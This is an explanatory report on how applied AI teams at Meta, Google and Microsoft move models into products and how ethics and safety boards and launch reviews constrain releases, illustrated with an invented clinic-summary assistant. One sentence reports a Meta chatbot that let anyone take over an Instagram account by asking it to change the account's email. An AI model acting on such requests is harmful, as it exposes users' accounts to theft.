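# Applied AI at Large Technology Companies: From Research to Deployment, and the Case for Internal Ethics and Safety Boards

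## What are applied AI teams, and what do ethics and safety boards do?

Applied AI is the work of turning artificial intelligence models and research into things people use, such as a spam filter, a coding assistant or the written answer at the top of a search page. At large technology companies, applied AI teams do this work. They build products, features or internal tools, and their managers judge them mainly on whether these ship and whether people use them. The same systems can do harm, for instance by giving wrong medical information or by working worse for one group of people than for another. Several companies have therefore set up an ethics or safety board, a standing group that reviews the company's AI work for harm and may include employees, outsiders or company directors. Some of these boards can only advise, while a few can stop a release. People disagree about whether either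 kind changes much of what reaches the public.

### Research groups, applied teams and product teams

A research group produces knowledge in the form of new methods, models and published papers. Its members traditionally build their reputations on discoveries. Meta (2022) described the mission of FAIR, its fundamental research lab, as achieving breakthroughs through "research excellence, open science, and broad collaboration". The company also had applied AI teams, called "AI for Product" teams, which worked on recommendations, advertising and protecting users.

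A product team is responsible for what the customer sees. It chooses the features, sets the schedule and is accountable for revenue and user numbers. An applied team may sit inside one product team or serve several. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) drew on interviews with 25 people, most of them ethics workers at technology companies, and concluded that product teams hold the power. Product managers find the money and time for any work, and teams guide their work by "North Star" metrics, the few headline numbers the company wants to raise.

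Suppose a researcher discovers that a language model often misses the word "not" in doctors' notes. The research group will write a paper about the fault, the applied team will need to fix it, and the product team may have to move a launch date it has promised to customers.

Job titles are a poor guide to whether someone does research or engineering. Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, read public job descriptions at large AI companies and argued that the two kinds of role now overlap heavily. Amazon expects its "applied scientists" to carry an algorithm from first idea to running service. Anthropic gives all its technical staff one title. Microsoft keeps a separate research division but expects its researchers to build prototypes and help move them into products. Job adverts list the skills a company wants but contain little about how it judges people after hiring them. Two engineers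 with identical skills can feel very different pressures if only one of them needs a launch to win promotion.

A company can also change what it rewards a group for without renaming the group. Huang and Weinberg of The Information reported that Meta had pushed FAIR to contribute more to products and had added another review before its researchers could publish.

The meaning of "applied AI" varies from company to company. OpenAI's Applied AI Engineering team belongs to the sales side of the company (OpenAI, 2026). Its engineers help customers build on OpenAI's models and share what they learn with research and product staff, while other engineers build OpenAI's own products. Meta's similarly named division handles tools, data collection and evaluations to speed up improvements to Meta's models, according to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*. It is a borderline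 case of applied AI because the internal tools it builds are for the people who train models.

### One feature, from model to monitoring

In this invented example, a company sells doctors' clinics the software their patients use to write to them. A nurse may open forty messages on a Monday morning, so an applied AI team proposes an assistant that puts a two-line summary above each one. One patient writes four paragraphs about a repeat prescription and mentions, in the last sentence, a tightness in the chest on the stairs. The summary "Requests prescription refill" would be accurate for most of that message, but dangerous because it omits the chest tightness.

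**The model.** The assistant needs a general language model, which the company's research group has trained or the company rents from a supplier. Whoever controls the model can withhold it or train it further. If it is one of the company's most advanced models, a frontier safety framework may also apply. This is a company's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities in such models to required safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, a rule might require the company to strengthen its defences against theft and misuse before release. Such rules would not catch the missing chest pain, because they address what the most dangerous users could do with a model, while the problem at the clinic comes from a nurse trusting a summary in routine work.

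Applied engineers build a prototype by writing instructions for the model, connecting it to the clinic software and trying it on old messages with patients' names removed. Changes are easiest at this point. The engineers can make the assistant list every symptom, or have it flag urgent messages without summarising any. The product manager can also drop the idea. Several people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed recalled an ethical problem where the right remedy was to leave AI out of the feature. They also valued early consultation, but product teams often came to them only after training a model, when the launch was close.

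The company runs a limited test of the assistant in its own staff clinic, then in two outside clinics that have agreed to take part. Someone should set the passing threshold beforehand, such as fewer than one message in 1,000 in which the summary drops an urgent symptom. If testers see no failures in *n* messages, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so they need about 3,000 messages without a failure to support that claim. Two clinics may not supply that many in a fortnight. The product manager can extend the test, the applied team can change the feature, and either clinic can withdraw.

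The trial in the staff clinic already counts as deployment, which means putting an AI system into use. Deployment can be external, to customers or the public, or internal, to the company's own staff and systems. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development by whether the system is doing useful work yet. They point out that companies often run internal systems with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and that internal use produces none of the complaints and press coverage that alert outsiders to a bad product. These gaps matter more if, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts, the most advanced future systems are used first inside the companies that build them. A company that reviews a system only before public release may be reviewing something its staff have relied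 on for months.

**The launch review** is the procedure a system must pass inside the company before release. For the medical assistant, lawyers would look at health privacy law, security engineers would check whether a malicious message could hijack the assistant, and other reviewers would go through the test results. Each can ask for changes, but whether any of them can block the launch depends on the company's rules. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Some described boards that used scores or thresholds to decide whether a system could go ahead. Others described reviews at several checkpoints, which gave developers time to improve a model or let them proceed on conditions.

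A launch review doesn't have to include anyone whose job is to look for harm. A director-level employee interviewed by Ali and colleagues said he had never needed the company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and every launch had its metrics.

A referral passes a case from the team that builds a system to the body that reviews it. If the product manager alone decides what to refer, reviewers see only the cases that the manager already finds doubtful. In the organisations that Hadley and colleagues studied, the two finance boards reviewed every model, with more scrutiny for the riskier ones, while one health board reviewed systems when their developers asked. A board that waits for requests would hear about the chest-pain problem only if the applied team had noticed it first and wanted advice.

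**Launch and monitoring.** A senior manager approves the release, perhaps to a small share of clinics at first. The product team then watches complaints, nurses' corrections and samples of summaries. It can narrow the feature, return to an earlier version or switch it off. By now, switching it off would disrupt clinics that have arranged their mornings around the assistant. The feature can also change without the product team editing it, because a new version of the underlying model will write different summaries. Someone has to decide whether that calls for a new launch review.

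### Three bodies with similar names

A responsible AI team consists of full-time staff who assess and reduce harms from the company's AI. In the example, they would build the test for missed symptoms, run it on messages from patients writing in a second language, and suggest fixes. They usually have no product of their own. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people doing such work at eight companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. One recalled a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers that had to look for products to work on. The interviewers treated defined release procedures as a mark of established practice, because without them the work depended heavily on personal contacts.

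An ethics or safety board meets to give advice or make decisions. It might read the responsible AI team's results on the assistant and recommend another month of testing, but its members would not normally run the tests. Many members have other jobs, and five of the eight review boards that Hadley and colleagues tabulated relied on volunteers.

The board of directors has legal authority over the company and owes it legal duties. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. In a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, directors must weigh that purpose alongside profit. Directors would probably never hear of the medical assistant unless it hurt someone. An ethics board is separate from the board of directors unless it is a committee of directors. In a dispute, directors can remove the executives, but executives can usually close an ethics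 board that they created.

### Sorting the oversight bodies

Most ethics and safety boards differ in who sits on them, whether their decisions are binding, and what they review. Some make decisions that management must follow, while others only give advice, which management may ignore. Members who are employees can see much of the company's internal information but depend on the company for their salaries. Outside members are freer to object, but they know mainly what the company chooses to show them.

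A board's membership does not determine how much power it has. Of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues studied, three had no decision power, including the only one at a technology company. The other five decided by majority, by unanimous vote, by consensus or through their co-chairs. Eight boards are far too few to show what is typical, but they show that an internal committee can hold a veto.

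What a body reviews matters just as much. One that reviews principles might approve the statement that AI should support clinicians without seeing a summary. One that reviews models might test the underlying language model thoroughly and pass it. Only a review of the product, using clinic messages, is likely to find that a summary left out the chest pain.

The table places four bodies by these questions. Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras; the other companies are better known for software.

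| Body | Members | Force | What it reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Aether Committee | Employees | Advisory | Principles and their application |
| Axon's former AI ethics board | Outsiders | Advisory | Products |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Outsiders | Binding on individual posts | Decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors | Binding | Models |

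Meta's Oversight Board only loosely fits the definition of an ethics and safety board, because its binding power covers what users may post but not the release of AI models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust falls outside the definition because it elects directors and does not review products or models itself.

Committees of directors may become more common. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary commitment in September 2026. The commitment calls for an independent board-level committee to review internal progress reports on each company's controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and reviewing progress reports does not give a committee the power to halt a release.

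Critics of all these arrangements often accuse companies of ethics washing, which means using the appearance of ethical oversight to improve their reputation or avoid regulation without changing their conduct. Because the charge is about conduct, a company could answer it with evidence such as a launch that its board delayed or changed, but not with a charter that gives the board impressive powers. Ali and colleagues thought the term was too simple for what they found, which they called decoupling, where a company's stated policy, daily practice and results diverge. The ethics workers they interviewed did get some products changed, usually by finding a sympathetic engineer or presenting the problem as one of quality. In other cases, similar concerns led to no change, often even though colleagues said they were glad to help.

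## How did the large companies move from AI research to deployment?

The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed depended on product teams for time and money. Since 2022 Meta, Google and Microsoft have tied more of their AI work to products, and some of the staff who assess harm have moved with it. Meta has reorganised most often, and outsiders can follow the changes closely because so many of its internal memos have reached the press.

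| Date | Fundamental research at Meta (FAIR) | Applied and product AI at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Under Jerome Pesenti, the new head of AI | Also under Pesenti |
| June 2022 | Moves to Reality Labs, the virtual and augmented reality division | Splits up among the product divisions |
| February 2023 | Unchanged | A new generative AI group forms |
| January 2024 | Joins the generative AI group in one organisation | Same organisation |
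| May 2025 | Stays outside the new structure | Divides into an AI products team and AGI Foundations, which builds models |
| August 2025 | Under Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer | Also under Wang |
| March 2026 | Unchanged | Applied AI Engineering forms under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer |

### Meta's lab and its applied teams

Mark Zuckerberg and the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, in December 2013, when the company was still called Facebook. Goldman (2025) interviewed seven former employees, several of them from the lab, for *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*. One who left in 2021 remembered that researchers could pitch a project in robotics or speech recognition to their manager and "just do it". Some of the results still reached users, in features such as photo tagging and in the detection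 of extremist posts.

Other people did most of the product work. By 2016 Facebook had a separate Applied Machine Learning group under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had worked on ranking adverts and would later lead the company's responsible AI team. His group built shared tools that let ordinary product engineers train models. Pesenti, who arrived in 2018, ran both the research and the applied side.

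His central organisation lasted until June 2022, when Meta moved its applied teams into the product groups. Meta said centralisation had helped in some areas but had made deep integration difficult, because "the last mile proves to be too far for downstream teams". For example, a central team might build a better recommendation model for Instagram, but Instagram's engineers would still have to fit it to their own data and keep it running. If they had no stake in the model, they might not use it. Under the new arrangement, the product groups owned these systems, on condition that they kept investing in newer AI as well as maintaining what they had.

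FAIR kept its charter, and Joelle Pineau, one of its leaders, took charge of a new group to evaluate AI progress across the company. Goldman reports that many researchers still left after FAIR moved to Reality Labs. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the reorganization. Heath, in *Meta’s head of AI to depart in group reorg*, connected the reorganization with Meta's plans for the metaverse and its competition with TikTok.

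### How Llama left the research lab

In February 2023, FAIR published Llama, the language model that made Meta competitive again, and Meta formed its generative AI product group. FAIR also developed Llama 2, released that July, but more than half of the original Llama paper's 14 authors had left within six months of its publication. Goldman recounts that The Information traced many of the departures to a fight over computing resources with another Meta research team, whose rival model the company eventually abandoned.

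The product group then took over Llama. In January 2024 Meta combined that group with FAIR, which one former FAIR leader called a "blow", and FAIR had little involvement in Llama 4, released in April 2025. Outside researchers criticised the release as rushed and suspected that the performance figures were inflated. The reorganisation may have contributed, but Meta was also hurrying to catch up with rivals such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a research lab under the same orders might have hurried too.

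Former employees disagreed about how much was lost. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR, called its years of freedom a "honeymoon period" and said the return to products was natural. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, thought companies that wanted fundamental research should give universities money without conditions and keep their own labs close to product teams. LeCun denied that FAIR was dying and argued that a separate product group left the lab free to pursue long-term work.

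The next seven months went against him. In May 2025 Meta divided its generative AI work between a products team and a models team. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* quoted a memo in which Chris Cox, the chief product officer, said he wanted to give each organisation "more ownership" and reduce dependencies between them. That structure lasted three months. Executives were unhappy with the reception of Llama 4, and Meta dissolved the models team, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*

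By then Zuckerberg had hired Wang from the data company Scale AI. *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) described how Wang gathered all of Meta's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs, named after the goal of AI far more intelligent than people. Wang told staff the change would bring "more velocity over the long term". According to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, Wang's own TBD Lab would build the large language models, FAIR would continue with basic science, a products and applied research team under Nat Friedman would put models and research into consumer products, and a fourth team would handle infrastructure.

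In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 AI jobs across FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but none at TBD Lab. Meta protected the research most likely to yield its next large model, while exploratory researchers and some product staff lost their jobs, so the cuts were not simply a shift from research to products. The Decoder reported that LeCun had struggled to get money for fundamental research. He left in November to start his own company.

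### Applied AI Engineering

In March 2026 Meta created another applied organisation outside Wang's labs. *Meta Builds New AI ‘Data Engine’ Teams to Train Smarter Models* (Jungco, 2026) described a memo in which Saba argued that good models depend on real-world data and feedback as well as on researchers and computing power. One of his two teams would carry out tasks itself to generate data and test results for the people training the models.

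Saba reports to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, so the people supplying the data and the people training the models answer to different executives. Some observers read this as a demotion for Wang, but sources at Meta told NDTV that it was not. Wang was still chief AI officer in late November 2026, when *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his warning that humanity might lose control of such systems.

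The plan allowed up to 50 employees for each manager. A manager with 50 employees who spent a 40-hour week only talking to them would have 48 minutes for each. This structure removes layers of approval, but it also gives an engineer who is worried about a system less time with their manager, the person most likely to be able to act on the concern.

The organisation grew quickly. In May 2026 Meta moved about 7,000 employees into four new or recently formed groups, including Saba's, and laid off roughly 8,000 others. Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, explained why in a memo quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026): "We believe this will make us more productive and make the work more rewarding". *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) put Applied AI at 6,500 people by June. Some were experienced engineers Meta had drafted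 to label data, and they called the unit "the gulag". Bosworth himself called the reorganisation "atrocious".

Its purpose had also widened. HR Reporter's *Meta reassigning 7,000 workers to AI roles amid layoffs*, citing Reuters, describes Applied AI as one of two groups developing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, to do work that Meta's staff now do. Using these agents inside Meta would be internal deployment. Unlike most internal deployment, this project drew loud complaints, because employees could see how it would affect them. More than 1,000 signed a petition against software that recorded their mouse movements to train the models.

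The transfers also took people away from systems already in use. In *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, Gergely estimated that infrastructure and product teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to AI training work, on top of the layoffs. He linked the upheaval to a series of failures, including one that let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking an AI chatbot to change the account's email address. He did not show that a particular transfer caused that flaw, but he had spoken to teams that had lost engineers with critical knowledge of their systems. A launch review is less useful if the people who understand the product have left.

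Gergely also relayed a Reuters account of a larger plan, under which teams of three to five people would use AI to do the work of ten to twenty. Zuckerberg called off preparations for a second round of cuts, due in November, hours before the first round began. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) attributes the failure to AI that was not good enough for the job.

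By September, Meta was asking some engineers in Applied AI whether they would like to be managers again, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026). Tronco described the division's job as training models and speeding their deployment in Meta's products, which is closer to the usual meaning of applied AI than the description in Saba's original memo.

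### Google and Microsoft

Google had two large AI labs, Google Brain and the London company DeepMind, which it bought in 2014. In April 2023 it merged them as Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, who reports to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai said that one team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress and build more capable systems more safely. In October 2024 Google also moved the team behind its Gemini chatbot app into Google DeepMind, to get new models into the app sooner. Meta had done the opposite by sending its applied teams out to product divisions, but Goldman observed a similar result at Google, where the merged lab concentrated more on Gemini and less on the foundational research its predecessors had pursued.

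Google also became more cautious about publishing. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, had told researchers to share their work only after Google had turned it into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The lab still published other work. In May 2024 it described AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, in *Nature*, but it released the code only six months later, after other scientists had protested.

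Microsoft combined research and product teams in 2016, when it put Microsoft Research, the Bing search engine and the Cortana assistant into one group of about 5,000 people. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run Microsoft AI, a division for consumer products such as the Copilot assistant, Bing and the Edge browser. He reported to the chief executive, Satya Nadella. In January 2025 Nadella formed another division, CoreAI, for the tools and services that software developers use, and told staff that the company's internal boundaries did not matter to customers or competitors.

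Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI for its most advanced models and had invested billions of dollars in the company. Much of the move from research to deployment was therefore a handover from OpenAI to Microsoft, whose staff often first saw a model when it was nearly finished. Microsoft Research continued as a separate division, and in November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to build advanced models within Microsoft AI.

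### What happened to the responsible AI teams

Pesenti's organisation had started Meta's responsible AI team. When Meta broke up that organisation in June 2022, the team moved to the Social Impact group, while the engineers working on recommendations and adverts moved to product engineering. Three months later, Meta closed a different group, Responsible Innovation, which had looked for ethical problems in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Fortune (2022) reported that closure alongside cost cuts at a time of falling profits and a slumping share price.

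Meta laid off some members of its responsible AI team early in 2023, as TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* noted. In November it moved most of the remaining members to the generative AI group and the others to AI infrastructure, Bastian reported in *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. A spokesman, Jon Carvill, said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company and that the change would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs".

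Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. In March 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and that Microsoft had then eliminated it during wider layoffs. In a recording of a meeting that October, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that senior executives wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands very quickly and that the team's work was moving into the product teams. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in product teams.

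One case shows how hard it is to judge such a team's influence from outside. Ethics and Society warned that an image generator for Bing could damage artists' livelihoods and proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the product without adopting the team's proposals. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns.

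In April 2024 Pichai also moved Google's responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, saying he wanted them closer to the people who build the models.

### Why the companies reorganised

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the move to deployment. Meta formed its generative AI group and Google merged its labs within five months of ChatGPT's release, and the executives involved repeatedly spoke of speed. But the shift began before ChatGPT, whose success seems to have accelerated it. Meta's breakup came in June 2022, when TikTok was the more pressing rival, and Montgomery described the rush to release OpenAI's models a month before ChatGPT's release. By 2026 the stakes were much higher. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, reported that Meta's finance chief had warned that failure of the company's AI bet would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

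The cost of computing explains which researchers lost out better than it explains why companies turned to products. Former FAIR staff told Goldman that the lab got less computing power than Meta's generative AI teams, a claim the company would neither confirm nor deny. But the early fight over Llama was between two research teams. Large models are so expensive that a company can afford few competing attempts, so it has reason to merge labs even if it plans no product.

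Cost is a weaker explanation for the layoffs. SiliconANGLE's *Meta shifts 7,000 employees into four new AI units* (2026) described the savings from the May 2026 cuts as going straight into AI, which was taking up most of Meta's $125–145 billion capital budget. Even at a generous $400,000 a year for each of the 8,000 departing employees, the cuts would save $3.2 billion a year, less than 3% of that budget. Meta had just raised the budget by $10 billion in a single revision. It was also hardly short of cash, with first-quarter revenue of $56.3 billion. Its abandoned plan for much smaller teams suggests that executives also expected AI to replace much of the work.

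The wish to bring safety staff closer to products is the hardest explanation to assess, because it is reasonable, given how late product teams often consult ethics workers, but also convenient for the companies. Google's transfer fits it fairly well, since it moved existing teams to where the models were built. Meta's record fits less well, because in 2022 the company separated its responsible AI team from the engineers running recommendations and adverts, and in 2023 it laid off some of the team before moving the rest closer to a product group. At Microsoft, Montgomery gave the team both reasons at the same meeting, and five months later the company dismissed the few who remained.

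Staff who move into a product group also begin reporting to a manager who wants the product to launch. They may hear about a fault months earlier than a central team would, but they may find it harder to insist on a delay.

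## How do applied AI teams shape what is released and when?

An applied team and its product manager can shape a release in five ways. They choose the metric that defines success, hold most of the evidence about the product, classify its risk, set the launch date, and either fix the faults that people find or leave them unfixed. A manager who wants a launch therefore rarely has to overrule a reviewer to get one. All five are ordinary parts of making software, and a team can do them in good faith, which makes their effect on a release hard to spot, even for people inside the company.

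### Who the researchers interviewed

Most of the evidence comes from interviews with people whose job is to raise ethical concerns. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) combined fieldwork with 17 interviews at technology companies that had more than 1,000 employees and a base in California. Most of the interviewees were team leaders with some formal responsibility for ethics. The paper argues that such staff work within beliefs they can't easily challenge: that talented engineers can solve any problem, that technology is the way to do it, and that the market will reward the best solution. Checklists and software toolkits fit those beliefs well, but dropping a profitable product does not.

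Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. They spoke to 21 people who had worked on responsible AI and four machine learning staff who had not. They also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars. They heard how people in the field describe their work but did not observe launch decisions.

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people between February and July 2023, 18 of them from companies with at least 80,000 employees. They asked whether participants had established new procedures and whether those procedures had changed any products. Many had established procedures, but participants often admitted that they knew little about how product teams made decisions.

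These studies explain well how a product team gets its way, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Few product managers outside ethics work gave their account, and several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had lost their jobs in layoffs, which may have affected what they said. All three studies describe companies as they were in mid-2023 or earlier, before Meta broke up its responsible AI team.

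*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. More than 120 reported that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Most relied on interviews, usually with a few dozen people, so the 120 papers can't be counted as independent measurements. Still, researchers kept reporting the same thing through six years of changes in staff and technology. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how the industry looks.

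### Choosing the success metric

Suppose the company behind the clinic assistant judges it by the minutes it saves each nurse. A summary that lists every symptom takes longer to read, so it will score lower than a shorter one that sometimes leaves out chest pain. If the company judged the assistant by how quickly nurses open urgent messages, the longer summary might score higher. The reviewers may see only the version that scored best. To detect this, one would look for a safer version that the team built, tested and then dropped because of its score.

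Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that depended on user engagement. The company pursued engagement by default, so anyone who wanted to reduce it had to justify doing so. To make the case for adding friction to the company's AI products, the intern had to find evidence that the harm from leaving them unchanged outweighed what the company would lose. He never saw evidence that strong.

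Product teams can fairly reply that a metric at least gives them something to aim at. When ethics workers introduced tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they needed, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often nobody could say. One worker had heard early in his career that everything would change if the chief executive adopted a headline metric for fairness. That may be too hopeful, since Deng and colleagues describe research in which practitioners ran all the fairness metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some and used them to defend the model.

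### Holding the evidence

The applied team has the logs, the test results and the engineers who know what the system does with real data, while reviewers usually work from a report. Suppose the report on the clinic assistant gives an accuracy of 99% over 3,000 messages, which means 30 bad summaries. If only 60 of the 3,000 messages mention an urgent symptom, all 30 bad summaries could be among them, so a reviewer who sees only the average can't tell whether the assistant is getting half of the urgent messages wrong.

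An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams had not given the ethics team access to a version of the system that matched what customers would use. Auditing it properly required writing scripts that collected the product's output from outside. Poor record-keeping can also make systems hard to audit. Other participants described models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left.

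Metcalf and colleagues found that some interviewees described engineers as best placed to judge whether a possible harm was realistic, which also left the engineers free to dismiss it.

Where companies required documentation before release, some senior leaders read it closely, asked how the team had chosen its tests, and flagged data that looked cherry-picked. A company could measure how much the team's control of the evidence affects reviewers' decisions by having them judge products from the team's reports, then again with full access to the logs, and counting the decisions that changed. None of these studies included this test because the researchers lacked the access it requires.

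### Classifying the risk

The clinic assistant can accurately be described as a tool for tidying an inbox or as one that influences which patient a nurse calls first. A company would probably review it much more thoroughly under the second description, and the applied team may write the description.

The team may also believe that its product needs no review. The director who said he had never needed the fairness team also told Ali and colleagues that ethical issues rarely surfaced at his "well-managed" company. Academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

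*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a similar attitude towards responsible AI (RAI) at one technology organisation. Its researchers set out to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits. After shadowing meetings and talking to staff, they concluded that the bigger problem was that practitioners felt disconnected from the process and resisted it. They held only five formal interviews, three of them with data scientists. The evidence for this route comes from one director and one organisation, so the case for it is weaker than for the others.

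Some companies limit the team's discretion. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) describes a procedure in which the product team fills in an impact assessment early on and the ethics team checks it. If the product has a sensitive use, such as decisions about bail, the two teams work out together whether it might treat some groups unfairly. Ali warned in the same article that a product team could tick the boxes for steps it was willing to take and ignore the harder questions. At some of the companies Ahlawat and colleagues studied, legal and policy staff flagged the high-risk products. Meta has automated some of its risk reviews.

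A company could check how well teams classify risk by having reviewers examine a random sample of the products that teams did not refer for review. If the reviewers found few serious problems, the company would have a good reason to trust the teams.

### Setting the launch date

Reviewers get whatever time remains before launch after the engineers finish the system. If the engineers finish a week late and the launch date doesn't change, the reviewers have one week less.

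Suppose the two test clinics supply 150 messages in total each working day. Testers need 20 working days to collect the 3,000 messages that could support a claim of fewer than one dropped symptom in 1,000. If the product manager chooses a release date that leaves only ten days for testing, they will collect 1,500 messages. Even if they find no dropped symptoms, they can then claim only a rate of fewer than one in 500. The product manager has accepted weaker evidence by choosing that date, perhaps without noticing.

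The applied scientist who lacked access to the real system also recalled the instructions before a major launch: the team would ship in three months, and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Another participant said product teams sometimes kept their release dates secret, which made it hard to start work early. Ali told Stanford HAI that managers sometimes refused ethics teams' requests for a delay. In studies from 2024 and 2025 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said short deadlines had reduced their bias tests to superficial checks.

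The evidence is stronger for deadlines than for the other routes, because people in different studies and years describe much the same experience. It is less clear that applied teams are responsible. According to Ali and colleagues, company leaders set launch timelines to beat investors' expectations. If so, the product manager is passing on pressure from those leaders. Project records could show who refused a delay and which planned tests the reviewers had to cut.

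### Building the fix

A reviewer can discover that an assistant overlooked a patient's chest pain, but the applied team has to fix the assistant. Its engineers could retrain the model on long messages with urgent symptoms buried in them, which might take weeks. They could also write a rule in an afternoon that flags any message containing the word "chest". That rule would work in a demonstration but miss a patient who writes that her heart feels squeezed.

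Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics workers had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measurement doesn't disrupt anyone's plans. One company added a blocklist before public demonstrations of new products, and the blocklist broke other systems. The same applied scientist guessed that product teams would choose a quick fix like this nine times out of ten if responsible AI staff were not involved. This is one person's impression, and that person also supplied the stories about the deadline and the missing access, so much of the study's most vivid evidence comes from a single source.

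The best sign of this route would be a fault that the company recorded before launch and that was still in the product afterwards. Two participants who worked on generative AI said their companies already knew about some of the faults that made the news after a release. A company can leave a fault in place in good faith. Some ethics workers negotiated a schedule of fixes over several releases because they thought it was impossible to solve everything first. One agreed with a decision to market a new product as very experimental, since users would then expect mistakes.

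Legal risk can outweigh executives' objections and harm to a product's results. One participant said that a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement from executives by calling something a regulatory requirement. Another, who worked on fairness, said it was almost impossible to get a fix made if it seriously hurt the product's results, unless there was a legal risk.

### Facebook's applied machine learning and responsible AI teams

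The fullest account of how a success metric works in practice is about Facebook, as Meta was then called. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) follows Joaquin Quiñonero Candela from building the company's AI to trying to make it less harmful. Hao interviewed him repeatedly for *MIT Technology Review*, and also interviewed executives and current and former employees, many of whom spoke anonymously.

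Quiñonero joined Facebook in 2012 from Microsoft Research, where his team had used machine learning to get more people to click on adverts. Building, training and testing a model at Facebook had taken six to eight weeks, and his engineers cut that to one. In 2014 he took charge of the Applied Machine Learning group, and by mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineering staff were using its shared tools.

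Facebook had so many new models that it needed a routine way to choose among them. Teams tried each model on a small share of users and measured likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too far, they discarded the model. Otherwise they deployed it and kept monitoring engagement. Krishna Gade, who managed engineers on the news feed from 2016 to 2018, described this process to Hao. His account comes close to the evidence that the interview studies lack, because the metric he describes was part of the release procedure.

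A former Facebook AI researcher told Hao that his team had repeatedly found that models built to maximise engagement increased political polarisation. The team also proposed showing users who seemed depressed less depressing material, even if that reduced engagement. He said that leaders hesitated over anything that reduced engagement, and that employees learned to drop projects that met resistance, since their pay depended on finishing what they started. Facebook said it could find no documentation of the proposal about depressed users.

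In April 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook users' data, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked Quiñonero to study the effects of the company's algorithms on society. Quiñonero's team began with five people. They discussed hiding comments that expressed extreme views, and some hoped the team would eventually be able to stop AI projects that broke its guidelines. But the team received little money at first.

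That September, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero and made AI bias the team's top priority, three weeks after President Trump had accused technology companies of bias against conservatives. The team got more money and staff, and it developed Fairness Flow, a tool for checking whether a model works equally well for different groups, such as speakers with different accents. In March 2021, product teams could still choose whether to use it, and Facebook still tied pay incentives to engagement and growth. Quiñonero's team had no mandate to work on the recommendation systems that spread misinformation.

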